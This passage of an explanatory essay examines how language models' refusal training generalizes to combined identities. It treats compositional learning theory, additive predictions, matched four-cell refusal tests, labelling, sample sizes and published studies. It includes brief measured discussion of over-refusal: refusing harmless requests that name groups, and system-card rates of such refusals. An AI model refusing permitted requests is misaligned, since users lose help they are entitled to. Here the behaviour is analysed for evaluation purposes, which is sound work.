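Here f1 is the contribution of the religion, f2 is the contribution of the gender, and f12 is the interaction, the part of the response that belongs to this pair alone. The interaction term allows the model to learn any training set, however irregular. But a pair that never occurred in training has no such term, so the response reduces to

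f(z1, z2) = f1(z1) + f2(z2).

A model's response to an input with three parts can also include the interaction between any two that occurred together in training. If the refusal data include attacks on Black women and on Muslims but none on Black Muslim women, the response to an attack on Black Muslim women is the sum of the separate contributions of "Black", "Muslim" and "women", plus the interaction between "Black" and "women". Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. It fits what Camposampiero and colleagues found when they trained more than 5,000 vision models. On most datasets, the models did better on an unseen combination the more parts it shared with its closest training example. A model should therefore handle attacks on Black Muslim women better if its training included attacks on Black women than if it included only attacks on each group separately.

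A model that can only add up separate values for each item cannot do some tasks, such as judging whether two items belong to the same hidden class. If A matches B and B matches C in training, then A must match C. But matching depends on how the two items relate, and adding a value for A to a value for C cannot express that. The model can memorize every training pair and still be unable to work out a new one.

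The theorem covers only kernel models, so Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained three kinds of deep vision network, including transformers, on tasks that a sum can solve. A conjunction-wise sum predicted these networks' responses well, although they could in principle have computed something more complicated.

### Memorization leak and shortcut bias

Even when adding is correct, a model may add badly. In one task, each part of a pair has a hidden value between −4 and 4, and the correct answer is their sum. The training set contains only pairs in which at least one value is 0. The model learns these pairs perfectly, but its answers to all the other pairs are too close to zero.

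The cause is how training distributes credit. Gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's weights, tends to spread the explanation of each answer over all the features that could account for it. Some of the credit therefore goes to the interaction term, which is missing when the pair is new. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. For this family of tasks they prove that the response to a new pair is m(v1 + v2), where v1 and v2 are the two hidden values and

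m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is the number of values that training pairs with every possible partner. S measures how strongly the representation encodes single parts compared with whole pairs. At its maximum of ½, the representation encodes nothing about pairs, so m is 1 and there is no leak. With S = 0.4, m is 0.67 if p = 1 and 0.89 if p = 4. Deep networks showed the same compression, and more varied training reduced it.

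A leak would pull the refusal rate for an unseen combination towards the average. Suppose a model refuses half of all attacks on an average target, and its separate contributions for "Druze" and "woman" should add up to a refusal rate of 95%. If m is 0.67, the actual rate will be about 88% (adding the contributions on the log-odds scale). This gap of seven points could appear just because the pairing is new, without any bias against Druze women as such. The same leak would raise the rate for combinations whose parts have little protection.

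Shortcut bias is a more serious failure. In another of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, the input consists of a context and two features, and the context determines which feature gives the answer. In the hardest version, the researchers removed every training example in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1. This meant that the context alone gave the correct answer for two-thirds of the remaining training examples. Models that relied on this shortcut could memorize the other third and reach a perfect training score. The shortcut always gives the wrong answer on the removed examples, and the deep networks did worse than chance on them. The networks did better than chance when the researchers removed fewer examples, so that the shortcut worked for only 9/16 of the training set.

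Refusal data can easily contain such a shortcut. If nearly every prompt that names Muslims is an attack and nearly every prompt that names Canadians is harmless, the name usually predicts the right answer. A model can rely on the name and memorize the exceptions. It will then mishandle pairings missing from the data, complying with attacks on Canadians and refusing harmless questions about Muslims. Adding more examples with the same imbalance won't help, since the shortcut works for those too.

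### Black women from three other groups

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, work out exactly which combinations an additive rule can reach from a given training set. They write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with a position for every group. If the positions stand for Black, white, man and woman, in that order, then a Black man is [1, 0, 1, 0] and

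Black woman = Black man − white man + white woman

[1, 0, 0, 1] = [1, 0, 1, 0] − [0, 1, 1, 0] + [0, 1, 0, 1].

"Black man" minus "white man" plus "white woman" gives "Black woman", because the first two differ only in race. The weights, +1, −1 and +1, sum to 1. The discrete affine hull of a training set contains every combination that can be written as a weighted sum of training combinations with weights that sum to 1. Mahajan and colleagues assume that each attribute adds its own term to the log-probability of an input. They prove that a model of this form that fits the training combinations exactly is also correct on every other combination in the hull, and that this guarantee cannot extend beyond the hull.

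To apply the rule to refusal, it is best to use odds, the number of refusals for each time the model complies. Adding contributions to the logarithm of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds. Suppose a model refuses 95% of attacks on Black men, 60% on white men and 80% on white women. The odds are 19, 1.5 and 4, so the prediction for Black women is

19 ÷ 1.5 × 4 ≈ 50.7,

or a refusal rate of 98%. Doing the same sum with the percentages would give 115%. The choice of scale is an extra assumption, since neither theory deals with refusal rates, and what looks like an interaction on one scale can disappear on another. A tester should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

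The inference is valid only if race and sex do not interact. The plaintiffs in DeGraffenreid in effect argued that they do, because GM's treatment of Black men and white women did not reliably indicate how it treated Black women. Testers can measure the interaction in a model directly. If the model in the example refuses only 80% of attacks on Black women, the odds of refusal are 4 instead of the predicted 50.7, so the interaction has reduced them by a factor of about 13.

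A model can be unfair even without any interaction between identities. If it refuses attacks on women less often than attacks on men, by the same factor within every race, the additive rule will predict its behaviour perfectly. The rule predicts the model's other responses, but the three criteria from discrimination law are still needed to judge whether those responses are fair.

A training set can contain every part of a combination and still leave the combination outside the hull. For example, a set with attacks on only Black men and white women includes all four groups, but the model's refusals for Black men could depend on "Black" or on "man", which would lead to different predictions for Black women. Adding attacks on white men links the two combinations and resolves the ambiguity. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) measures the effect of a single link of this kind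 in networks trained on 200 artificial worlds. After the researchers added one linking fact, the networks got 77.4% to 100% of the held-out combinations right, depending on depth. Copies that continued training without the link got 2.6% to 10.9% right.

The experiment closest to refusal uses CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the identities they mention. Mahajan and colleagues removed one pairing of label and identity at a time from the training data, such as toxic comments about a particular group, and then tested on all pairings. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst pairing fell from 61.0% to 55.9%. With a training method they built on the additive rule, it fell from 70.0% to 67.9%. These losses are fairly small, but on MultiNLI, another language dataset, the same procedure reduced worst-pairing accuracy under ordinary training from 68.0%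 to 7.5%. The size of the loss evidently depends a great deal on which shortcuts a model can learn from the remaining data.

### How many combinations fix the rest

Khorramrouz and Levy's list gives 5,250 combinations of a nationality, a religion, a gender and a sexual orientation. If the additive rule holds, very few of them are enough to determine the others. Choose any baseline, for example a straight Christian Canadian man, and then change one attribute at a time. There are 20 other nationalities, 9 other religions, 4 other genders and 4 other orientations, so the number of combinations needed is

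1 + 20 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 38.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study concepts that each have two values. Each training set contains one anchor combination and, for each concept, one combination that differs from the anchor only in that concept. They prove that a linear classifier trained on any such set can handle every combination, and give the same answers whichever set it learned from, only if the model's representation is a sum of separate components, one for each concept, and changes in different concepts point in perpendicular directions. Large vision models partly have this structure, and those with more of it do better on unseen combinations.

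The count rises if any two groups may interact. Each pair of non-baseline groups from different attributes then needs a term of its own, and there are

(20 × 9) + (20 × 4) + (20 × 4) + (9 × 4) + (9 × 4) + (4 × 4) = 428

of these, which brings the total to 466. Crenshaw's argument is about race and sex together, so anyone who accepts it needs at least the second count. If groups can also interact in threes, the total is 2,370, and if all four attributes can interact, nothing less than the full 5,250 will do. The moderate version of intersectionality, in which pairs matter but larger combinations add nothing further, is thus still quite cheap to check, at about 9% of all combinations.

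These are minimum numbers for a well-chosen set. A random choice needs more, because it may miss a group or repeat a combination. For m attributes with d groups each, Mahajan and colleagues prove that 2c(md + d log d) random draws put every combination in the hull with a probability above 1 − 1/c, provided d is large enough. With four attributes of 21 groups each, there are 194,481 combinations, and about 3,000 draws (less than 2% of that number) would give a probability above 90%.

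The figure of 38 combinations also depends on the tester measuring each response without error. To predict a combination that differs from the baseline in all four attributes, the tester adds four measured values and subtracts the baseline three times. If every measurement has the same independent error on the log-odds scale, the prediction's error is √(4 + 9), or about 3.6, times that of a single measurement. Measuring the baseline more often than the rest removes most of the excess. The memorization leak is a further problem for a developer who wants to use these counts to choose training data. With two attributes, the minimal design pairs only the baseline groups with every partner, so p = 1 and the leak is at its worst.

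### What scale changes

Large language models learn from far more text than any of these small networks, and enough data might make the counting unnecessary. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this possibility on image classifiers in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They controlled how many values each concept could take and how many partners each value had in training. With three values per concept and two partners for each, accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations but fell by 27–95% on unseen ones. The networks recognized some concepts, such as orientation, almost as well in unseen combinations, but accuracy on handwritten digits fell by about 78% when the digits appeared in new colours.

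When each value appeared with only one partner in training, quadrupling the number of images still left accuracy drops of 60–80%. Showing the networks more of the possible combinations worked much better. With less than about 10% of the combinations in training, the networks relied on spurious features and did no better than chance on new pairs. With more than about 75%, their representations became nearly additive and accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. Uselis and colleagues also prove that two partners per value are enough if the representation is already additive, but their networks needed most of the combinations to develop such a representation. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) similarly reports that, for a fixed number of training images, image-generating models benefit more from a wider variety of combinations than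 from extra images of the same ones.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, seem at first to disagree. They built artificial tasks by combining a few modules from a larger stock, trained ordinary networks on some tasks and tested them on the rest. Larger networks did better, as did networks trained on more tasks. The number of training tasks needed for success grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. This can work because, as Redhardt and colleagues prove, a general solution exists whose size grows only in proportion to the stock of modules, whereas memorizing every task takes a network whose size grows exponentially with the number of modules in a task.

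The disagreement is mostly about what counts as more data. For Redhardt and colleagues, it meant more distinct combinations, which also helped in the experiments with images. Their models succeeded only if every module occurred in training and no set of modules occurred only with one another. A dataset containing only attacks on Black men and white women would fail the second condition. Performance also fell noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were very common. If refusal training works the same way, it matters little that a few groups dominate a dataset, as they do in HateXplain, but it is a concern if other groups have hardly any examples.

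Apparent successes should be checked for test combinations that are equivalent to training combinations in a different form. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) finds that many positive results may come from this overlap. The more equivalents the two sets shared, the better models appeared to generalize when they had to answer directly, without intermediate steps. In a refusal test, if prompts were split by wording alone, "Muslim women" would count as a new combination even if "female Muslims" had appeared in training.

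*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven language models it examined represent combinations roughly as sums of parts. The models combine each word with its position or grammatical role, then add the results. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the researchers could edit the representation of a sentence so that "clever" described its subject instead of its object, and the model answered as if the words had been in the new order. Across 31 kinds of edit, the behaviour changed as intended 90.3% of the time.

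However, many earlier studies found networks failing on new combinations of familiar parts. In one from 2020, networks that had met "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop orderly representations only for the combinations they meet in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an old method that gives each word its own list of numbers. The numbers for "king", minus those for "man", plus those for "woman", come close to those for "queen". But word2vec only looks up each word's list, so if "queen" never occurred in training, its list would be arbitrary and the sum would not match it. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that it explains failures in large language models. Even so, it is a good reason not to accept an additive representation as proof that a model will refuse attacks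 on new combinations.

Dhar and colleagues found a similar mismatch in small, older models. Signals of compositional structure inside the models stayed fairly stable after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, but task scores rose in some cases and fell in others. One task tested whether a model knows that a trenchcoat is a coat and a turncoat isn't. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama fell from 95.6% to 71.1% on this task, while Llama 2 of the same size rose from 66.7% to 72.6%. Refusal training also comes late in training, so it too could change how a model uses what it already represents.

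### How far the theory reaches

The theorem about missing interaction terms assumes that representations are fixed and that training adjusts only how the model uses them. Large language models learn their representations, and refusal training can alter them. Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning, though, and kernel models sometimes describe fine-tuning quite accurately, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. But Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models, offer no bounds on the size of the effects in deep networks, and say that other ways of learning might escape the limits they describe. Reinforcement learning, which current models undergo along with supervised training, may be one of these. Fu and Liu found that it generalized better to new combinations than supervised training, which tended to overfit the most frequent combinations.

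A larger difficulty is that a language model is pretrained on many texts about Black women before refusal training begins, so its representation of them is unlikely to be just the sum of "Black" and "woman". It probably also encodes stereotypes about Black women and criticism of those stereotypes. Refusal training could build on these associations even if no refusal example names Black women. The combination is then new only to refusal training, as with "unseen" groups, and the model may do better than an additive rule predicts. It could also do worse if pretraining text often presents contempt for people with a particular combination of identities as normal.

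Pretraining also breaks the theory's assumption that any two religions are equally different. A language model very likely represents the Druze as closer to Muslims than to Methodists, so refusals learned for Muslim women may carry over to Druze women more readily than the counting suggests, and refusals learned for Methodist women less readily.

For these reasons, the additive rule is more useful as a null hypothesis than as a description of how language models work. It gives a number for each untested combination, and if the model's result clearly differs from that number, the model has either learned or missed something about the combination.

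### What to expect from refusal

A harmful request aimed at a combined identity has at least three parts: its content and the two groups that make up its target. Calling people lazy demeans any target, so a model that gives enough weight to the content can refuse without any interaction terms, and should handle new combinations well. Other attacks, such as the claim that Jews poison wells, demean a single group. To refuse these, the model needs an interaction between content and group, which it can learn from attacks on that group alone and then apply to attacks on Jewish women.

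An attack that makes sense only against a combination requires an interaction term between all three parts, which the theorem implies is missing for an unseen combination. Suppose a remark is insulting about Asian women because of a stereotype, but harmless about Asian men, white men or white women. If a model rightly refuses only 5% of requests for the remark about each of those three groups, its odds of refusing are 1 to 19 for each, so the additive prediction for Asian women is also 5%. A much higher rate would be good evidence that the model understands the stereotype, presumably from pretraining.

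Harmless prompts can help show whether a model reacts to group names or to content. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless requests that name neither of two groups and 20% of those that name only one. If each name separately multiplies the odds of refusal, the odds for a harmless request that names both are 0.25 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0204, or about 3, which means a refusal rate of 75%. Over-refusal could therefore be far worse for combined identities than for any single group. If the model responds to content, the rate should stay low.

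The predictions below are for attacks and assume the model has had ordinary refusal training. Two groups are "linked" if other training combinations connect them, as white men connect Black men to white women.

| Target in refusal training | Harm shared by all targets | Harm specific to the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Combination present, but with other attacks | Refusal about as often as for other trained combinations | More refusal than for a new combination, possibly because of the names alone |
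| Combination absent, groups linked | Refusal near the additive prediction, pulled somewhat towards the average | Refusal near the low rate for the same words about comparison groups, unless pretraining supplies the stereotype |
| Combination absent, groups not linked | No firm prediction if names matter; high refusal if the model responds to content | Low refusal, unless pretraining supplies the stereotype |
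| Combination absent, both groups seldom refused, such as Canadian men | High refusal if the model responds to content, low if it responds to names | Low refusal, with little help from either name |

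## Testing refusal for combined identities

To check an additive prediction, a tester must measure how often the model refuses to attack four targets: people in neither of two groups, people only in group A, people only in group B, and people in both. The first three refusal rates give the prediction for the fourth. The result means little unless the four sets of prompts, called cells, are comparable and large enough.

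### Matching the prompts

Filling the blank in a template with each of the four targets gives prompts that are otherwise identical, so any difference in refusal beyond chance comes from the target. Prompts taken from existing benchmarks are not matched in this way. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* warns that raw refusal rates can misrepresent how well models protect different groups, because some groups appear more often in the toxic prompts.

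The slot can hold either "people", "Muslims", "women" and "Muslim women", or "Christian men", "Muslim men", "Christian women" and "Muslim women". The first set suits the floor criterion, which compares a combination with each of its parts named alone. The second follows the comparison in Frappied and is usually better for measuring an interaction. Every target in it names two groups, so a model that reacts to any long or specific description of people will react to all four. However, the result depends on the baseline, and an interaction measured from Christian men may differ from one measured from Hindu men. Running both sets takes seven cells, since both include "Muslim women".

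Every template has to make sense for every target, so a request that relies on a stereotype about Muslim women belongs in a separate test of the specific-harm criterion. The target's wording could also matter. Khorramrouz and Levy found no significant difference when they replaced "Jews" with "Jewish people", but combined identities allow more variants, such as "women who are Muslim", so at least two are worth trying.

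The prompt should also omit the user's identity or describe it the same way in every cell. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models from 2024 and 2025 for jokes by one kind of person about another. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by a wealthy person about a poor one 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. Much of that gap could come from the change of target, but the speaker also mattered. The model refused jokes about bisexual people 20 percentage points more often when the request specified a straight speaker than when it specified no speaker. Mentioning the user's identity in only some cells would mix this effect with the one being tested.

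The tester then sends each prompt in a new conversation with the same settings. They should also send harmless requests about the same four targets in the same way, to show whether the model reacts to the names alone.

### Labelling the answers

Khorramrouz and Levy sorted answers into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. In a partial refusal, the model does what the user asked but adds a disclaimer or remarks about ethics. The user still gets the attack, so a partial refusal counts as a failure in measuring how well the model protects the target.

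A test with thousands of answers needs automatic labels, which can be unreliable. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) labelled the same answers both with a list of stock refusal phrases and with a small language model. The two methods agreed on only 77% of the answers. Mistral-7B's refusal rate was 62% according to the phrase list and 37% according to the language model.

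People therefore need to check a sample of the labels. In Khorramrouz and Levy's study, a list of stock phrases identified about 72% of the answers as refusals, and each model then labelled the rest of its own answers. Two graduate students independently labelled 500 of the answers. The automatic labels had an F1 score of 98.4% for refusal. (F1 combines the share of a label's uses that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.) For both partial refusal and compliance, F1 was only about 55%, mostly because the models labelled compliance as partial refusal. Merging these two labels removes that error, which is another reason to treat both as failures. Refusals made up 86% of the 500 answers, leaving only about 19 cases of compliance and 48 of partial refusal. Drawing equal numbers from each label and each cell would have made the check much more informative.

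Checking each cell separately matters because a labelling error that affects one target more than another can create a false interaction. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models on detecting hate speech. All had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but two missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. The models treated the other groups as protected but explained the same statement about women as personal dislike, or as aimed at one person. If a model with this bias labels refusals, it may miss the attack in a hostile joke about women and count the answer as a harmless alternative. The measured refusal rate would then be too high in both cells that mention women. Hiding the group's name from the human checkers would help keep the same bias out of their labels.

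### A worked example

Suppose a tester sends a model 400 prompts requesting attacks on each of four sets of people. The model refuses 40% of the prompts about people in neither group A nor group B, 70% for people only in A, 60% for people only in B and 72% for people in both. Four simple rules give different predictions for the last figure.

| Rule | Calculation | Predicted rate | Measured minus predicted |
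|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, on probabilities | 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.40 | 0.90 | −0.18 ± 0.09 |
| Additive, on log-odds | odds of 2.33 × 1.5 ÷ 0.67 = 5.25 | 0.84 | −0.12 ± 0.06 |
| Strongest part | the higher of 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.02 ± 0.06 |
| Average | (0.70 + 0.60) ÷ 2 | 0.65 | +0.07 ± 0.05 |

Only the strongest-part rule fits, because it is the only one for which the margin of error includes zero. On the probability scale, the interaction is

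I = r(both) − r(A) − r(B) + r(neither) = 0.72 − 0.70 − 0.60 + 0.40 = −0.18.

Each measured rate r has a variance of r(1 − r)/400. The four variances add up, so the standard error of I is

√[(0.2016 + 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24) ÷ 400] ≈ 0.047,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 0.09. On the log-odds scale, the model's odds of refusing attacks on people in both groups are 2.57, about half of the predicted 5.25. The two additive predictions differ by six points, but here both lead to the same conclusion.

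A negative interaction of this size shows that naming a second group adds much less protection than naming it alone would. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats people in both groups unfairly, and the 72% refusal rate narrowly meets the floor criterion. One possible reason for the interaction is that the model fails to recognize about 28% of the templates as attacks, whoever the target is, so adding a second name to them makes no difference. If so, the requests that succeed against people in both groups should mostly be the ones that also succeed against each group separately, which the tester can check because the templates match across cells.

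### Why the baseline has to be a sum

Many audits of combined identities use a simpler test, which is whether the combination fares worse than each of its parts. The equivalent test for extra protection is whether the model refuses attacks on the combination more often than attacks on either part. In the example it does, at 72% against 70% and 60%, so the combination would appear to get special protection, even though the interaction is in the opposite direction.

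Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, measured how often the simpler test goes wrong. They built 150 artificial datasets in which every attribute had its own effect and no two attributes interacted. With the kind of significance test that such audits commonly use, the simpler test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations per dataset. A combination can be further from the average than either of its parts just because two ordinary biases push in similar directions. The significance test doesn't prevent these errors, because it checks only whether identity has any effect.

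Their alternative fits a regression that gives each group its own contribution and has no interaction terms. They measure a combination's interaction by averaging what the regression leaves unexplained in the answers for that combination. To estimate how large this average could be by chance, they kept the additive part of every answer, randomly flipped the sign of the unexplained part, and refitted the regression, 2,000 times over. A combination counts as an interaction only if its standardized score exceeds the largest score among all 738 combinations in at least 95% of these sign-flipped datasets. On the artificial data, this method produced an average of 0.09 false flags per dataset. It found 84% of the interactions the researchers planted, compared with 32% for the simpler test after they corrected its significance test.

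They then asked 13 open models to rate 10,000 invented Indian personas on personality, anxiety and depression. On average, the additive method flagged 3.0% of the combinations and the simpler test flagged 7.1%, and only about nine combinations per model appeared on both lists. Most supposed interactions in such audits may therefore be ordinary effects of single attributes. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), which Rahul and colleagues list among the audits using the simpler test, reports that language models adjusted their explanations for students by caste, income, disability and other traits, and that the combined gaps were larger than the separate effects predict. The gaps may well be real, but the simpler test can't establish that they exceed the sum of the separate effects, because it only compares a combination with each of its parts.

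The main dataset had too few personas in each combination of caste and class, so Rahul and colleagues took personas and changed only two labels, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class. This gives the same four cells as a refusal test. In 12 of the 13 models, it revealed an interaction that the larger survey had missed. As a baseline, they used a second set of four cells, with two small changes in age and income that they did not expect to interact. A refusal test could use a similar baseline, such as two nationalities and two age groups that have little to do with each other. An interaction no larger than the baseline's is probably not worth explaining.

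Their results concern the traits that models attribute to people, so the 3.0% figure is not evidence about refusal. The method also needs some adjustment, because rounding creates departures from a sum. When the researchers rounded the artificial answers to a four- or five-point scale, the share of datasets with at least one false flag rose to 20%. A refusal label has only two values, so it would be safer to fit the additive model to the log-odds.

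*HInter* (2025) defines a "hidden" intersectional bias as one where changing two identity words together alters the output, but changing either word alone does not. A refusal test could look for templates where the model refuses to attack people in general, Muslims, or women, but complies when the target is Muslim women. These cases give developers concrete examples to read. They don't prove an interaction, though, because a yes-or-no refusal may depend on whether a graded score inside the model crosses a threshold. Two changes that are each too small to push the score past the threshold can do so together just by adding up.

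### How many prompts a test needs

An interaction of −0.18 is large, and 400 prompts per cell are enough to detect it. Smaller ones take far more. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size d at the 5% level, the number of prompts per cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ r(1 − r) ÷ d²,

where the sum covers all four refusal rates. For the rates in the example and d = 0.05, this gives

7.84 × 0.89 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 2,800.

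With 400 prompts per cell, the smallest interaction that the tester can detect with the same reliability is about 0.13, so finding no interaction rules out only large ones.

The formula treats the four cells as independent samples, but answers to the same template tend to agree across cells. For example, a model may refuse a crude insult for every target and a subtle one for none. Computing the interaction for each template and then averaging removes this shared variation. If the answers in any two cells have a correlation of 0.5, the number of templates needed falls by half, to about 1,400. Sending the same 400 prompts seven times would not adequately replace 2,800 templates, because repeats average out the randomness in a model's answers but give no information about other requests.

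Checking all 545 pairs on Khorramrouz and Levy's list at the 5% level should produce about 27 false alarms. These tend to cluster because the pairs share cells. If the refusal rate for people in neither group is three points too high by chance, every interaction calculated from it will also be three points too high. It therefore makes sense to measure the shared cells with extra prompts.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. That keeps the chance of even one false alarm at no more than 5%, but detecting an interaction of 0.05 then takes about 8,000 prompts per cell instead of 2,800. Another approach, which needs fewer prompts, is to test every pair at the 5% level and then retest only the flagged ones on new templates. If nothing interacts, the second round reduces 27 false alarms to one or two. But a real interaction with an 80% chance of detection in each round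 has only a 64% chance of passing both. Retesting is a good idea in any case. When Rahul and colleagues ran five of their models on a fresh sample of personas, only about half of the flagged combinations reappeared, even though their method controls strictly for false alarms.

### The main experiment on refusal

Khorramrouz and Levy provide the most direct evidence on refusal for combined identities. Their paper appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, but they tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024. They tested Gemini both with its safety filters off and with them set to block only the riskiest content. They took their 800 templates from WildGuardMix, a collection of mostly machine-written prompts, choosing short, generic requests that could target anyone.

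They first filled every template with each of their 41 single groups, which made 32,800 prompts. Among nationalities, the models refused attacks on Mexicans most consistently and attacks on Americans, Canadians and French people least often. Among religions, they refused attacks on Jews and Muslims most often and attacks on Taoists least often. They also refused attacks on transgender men and women more often than attacks on men and women in general, except for GPT-4o, where the differences between genders were not significant.

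The researchers then built 24 combinations from the groups at the two extremes and tested each on a random half of the templates, for 9,600 prompts in all. They left out sexual orientation because no orientation had a consistently high refusal rate. The results below are averages over GPT-4o and Llama.

| Combination | Refusal rate | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two well-protected groups, such as Mexican transgender men | Usually between the rates for the two groups | Average |
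| Two poorly protected groups including men, such as American men | Close to the lower of the two | Weakest part |
| Two poorly protected groups including women, such as American women | Close to the higher of the two | Strongest part |
| Transgender people with a poorly protected nationality or religion | Often well above the rate for the nationality or religion; in GPT-4o, sometimes above the rate for transgender people too | Strongest part, or additive where it exceeds both |
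| Men or women with a well-protected nationality or religion, such as Jewish men | Usually between the rates for the two groups | Average |
| Mexican women | An exception to the row above | Possibly additive |

Khorramrouz and Levy suggest that Mexican women are an exception because women are marginalized in Mexico. This implies that the models refused attacks on Mexican women more often than attacks on either Mexicans or women. The explanation is a guess, and one exception among 24 combinations could easily be due to chance.

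No single rule fits all the results. The additive rule does worst for two well-protected groups. If the model refuses attacks on each group more often than attacks on people in general, the additive rule predicts a combined refusal rate above both groups' rates, but the measured rate usually wasn't. These combinations also appear to miss the floor criterion, since adding a second well-protected group lowered the refusal rate below that of the better-protected one. The shortfalls may be small, however. For pairs of one well-protected and one poorly protected group, the refusal rate generally differed significantly from the poorly protected group's but not from the well-protected group's. The strongest-part rule may therefore be closer to the truth than the average rule for these mixed pairs, though a difference of about five points could go undetected with a few hundred prompts per target.

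Gender seems to have a large effect on refusal. Adding "transgender" tends to raise the refusal rate, while adding "men" tends to lower it or leave it at the lower of the two identities' separate rates. An additive rule has trouble explaining this pattern in GPT-4o. The model refused attacks on men and on transgender men about equally often when the prompt named them alone, so the rule predicts about the same rate for French men and French transgender men. Yet the rise in refusal for transgender combinations was especially large in GPT-4o. If the model did not show the same rise for men, the word "transgender" must increase refusal more beside a nationality than it does alone. That positive interaction would suggest that the model handles the combination differently from its parts.

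The published comparison can't show whether Mexican women are a real exception, because it compares each combination only with its parts named alone and leaves out people in neither group. Pairing each of four genders with each of four nationalities and two religions gives exactly 24 combinations, so the experiment very likely includes complete sets of four, such as American men, Mexican men, American women and Mexican women. Anyone with the models' answers may therefore be able to test for an exception using the rates for those four targets. With 400 prompts per target, the margin of error would be seven to nine points in each model, or less if the calculation uses the matched templates.

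The researchers ran the experiment only once, at settings that let answers vary between runs. This adds noise without favouring any group, so it matters most for the small differences. The weak labels for partial refusal and compliance hardly affect the table, which uses only full refusals, but they make it unsafe to conclude that models add more disclaimers for some combinations than for others.

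### Detectors and unfinished questions

Hate speech detectors give an earlier and much starker example of failure on combined identities. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on a public dataset of hateful and harmless text. The model correctly classified 81% of the texts about Black people and 73% of those about women, but only 41% of those about Black women. The figure was 67% for gay people but 43% for gay men. Every rule in the worked example would have predicted at least 73% for Black women.

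The dataset had only 144 training examples about Black women, compared with 1,580 about Black people and 1,652 about women. This shortage can't fully explain the detector's lower score for Black women, because the dataset also had 144 examples about East Asian people, and the detector reached 74% for that group. Unusual vocabulary doesn't explain the difference either, since the share of frequent words that also occurred in attacks on other groups was similar, at 45% for Black women and 47% for East Asians. The test sets may have been small (the researchers required at least 25 examples per group), but even then chance would not normally produce a gap of 33 points. Something about attacks on Black women was evidently harder for BERT to learn. This could be an interaction between race and gender, but the texts came from a dataset rather than matched templates, so the attacks themselves may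 have been subtler.

Shah and colleagues partly repaired the detector by making it assess whether each word has a hateful sense in its context. Accuracy rose to 59% for Black women and 57% for gay men, but overall accuracy fell by one point. Both figures remained well below those for the separate groups.

Later detectors are far more accurate, but Wang and Song's results for women show that they still have gaps between single groups. There is less evidence on combined identities. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) combined twelve English datasets partly because most earlier work had treated each demographic category independently and missed harms that target several identities at once. Refusal training that draws on the same kind of data would also have too few examples of these harms, though a large language model has other sources of knowledge about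 attacks on Black women.

Leidinger and Rogers's completion prompts come closer to testing refusal. They gave seven open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the openings of questions about more than 170 groups, such as "Why are" followed by the group's name. When prompts named only a gender, the models mostly refused more often for women than for men. When prompts combined gender and ethnicity, the models often refused more for men. Mistral refused more prompts about Black and white men than about Black and white women. Qwen did the same for Asian, Black, white and Hispanic people, and three other models refused more often for Black men than for Black women. Llama-2, which refused the most overall, refused relatively few prompts about Black women.

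An additive rule can't produce this reversal, because if naming women raises refusal in general, it should also raise it for Black people. The pattern therefore suggests a negative interaction for Black women in several models, unlike Khorramrouz and Levy's results for Mexican women. The evidence is weak because each group had only twelve question openings, with one answer sampled for each, which gives a margin of error of up to 28 points for one group in one model. The openings are also harmless until someone completes them, so refusing fewer of them is a fault only if the models then fill in stereotypes. Leidinger and Rogers did find that combined identities drew disproportionate stereotyping, so less refusal and more stereotyping seem to have occurred together in these models.

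### What developers report about 2026 models

No published study appears to have run a four-cell refusal test on a model released in 2026. Developers report safety test results in system cards, but the refusal figures are usually too general to help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a single harmless-response rate for requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% in Anthropic's app, where the model receives additional instructions. The model refused no harmless requests on its own and 0.34% in the app. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safe answers by category of harm, on deliberately difficult prompts, and finds the model at least as good as its predecessor.

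These results are impressive, but an average over so many kinds of requests can hide a complete failure on one target, just as a rate for all women can hide a low rate for Black women. To show how well refusal works for combined identities, developers would need to publish results for each target, or at least the worst result among the targets they tested.

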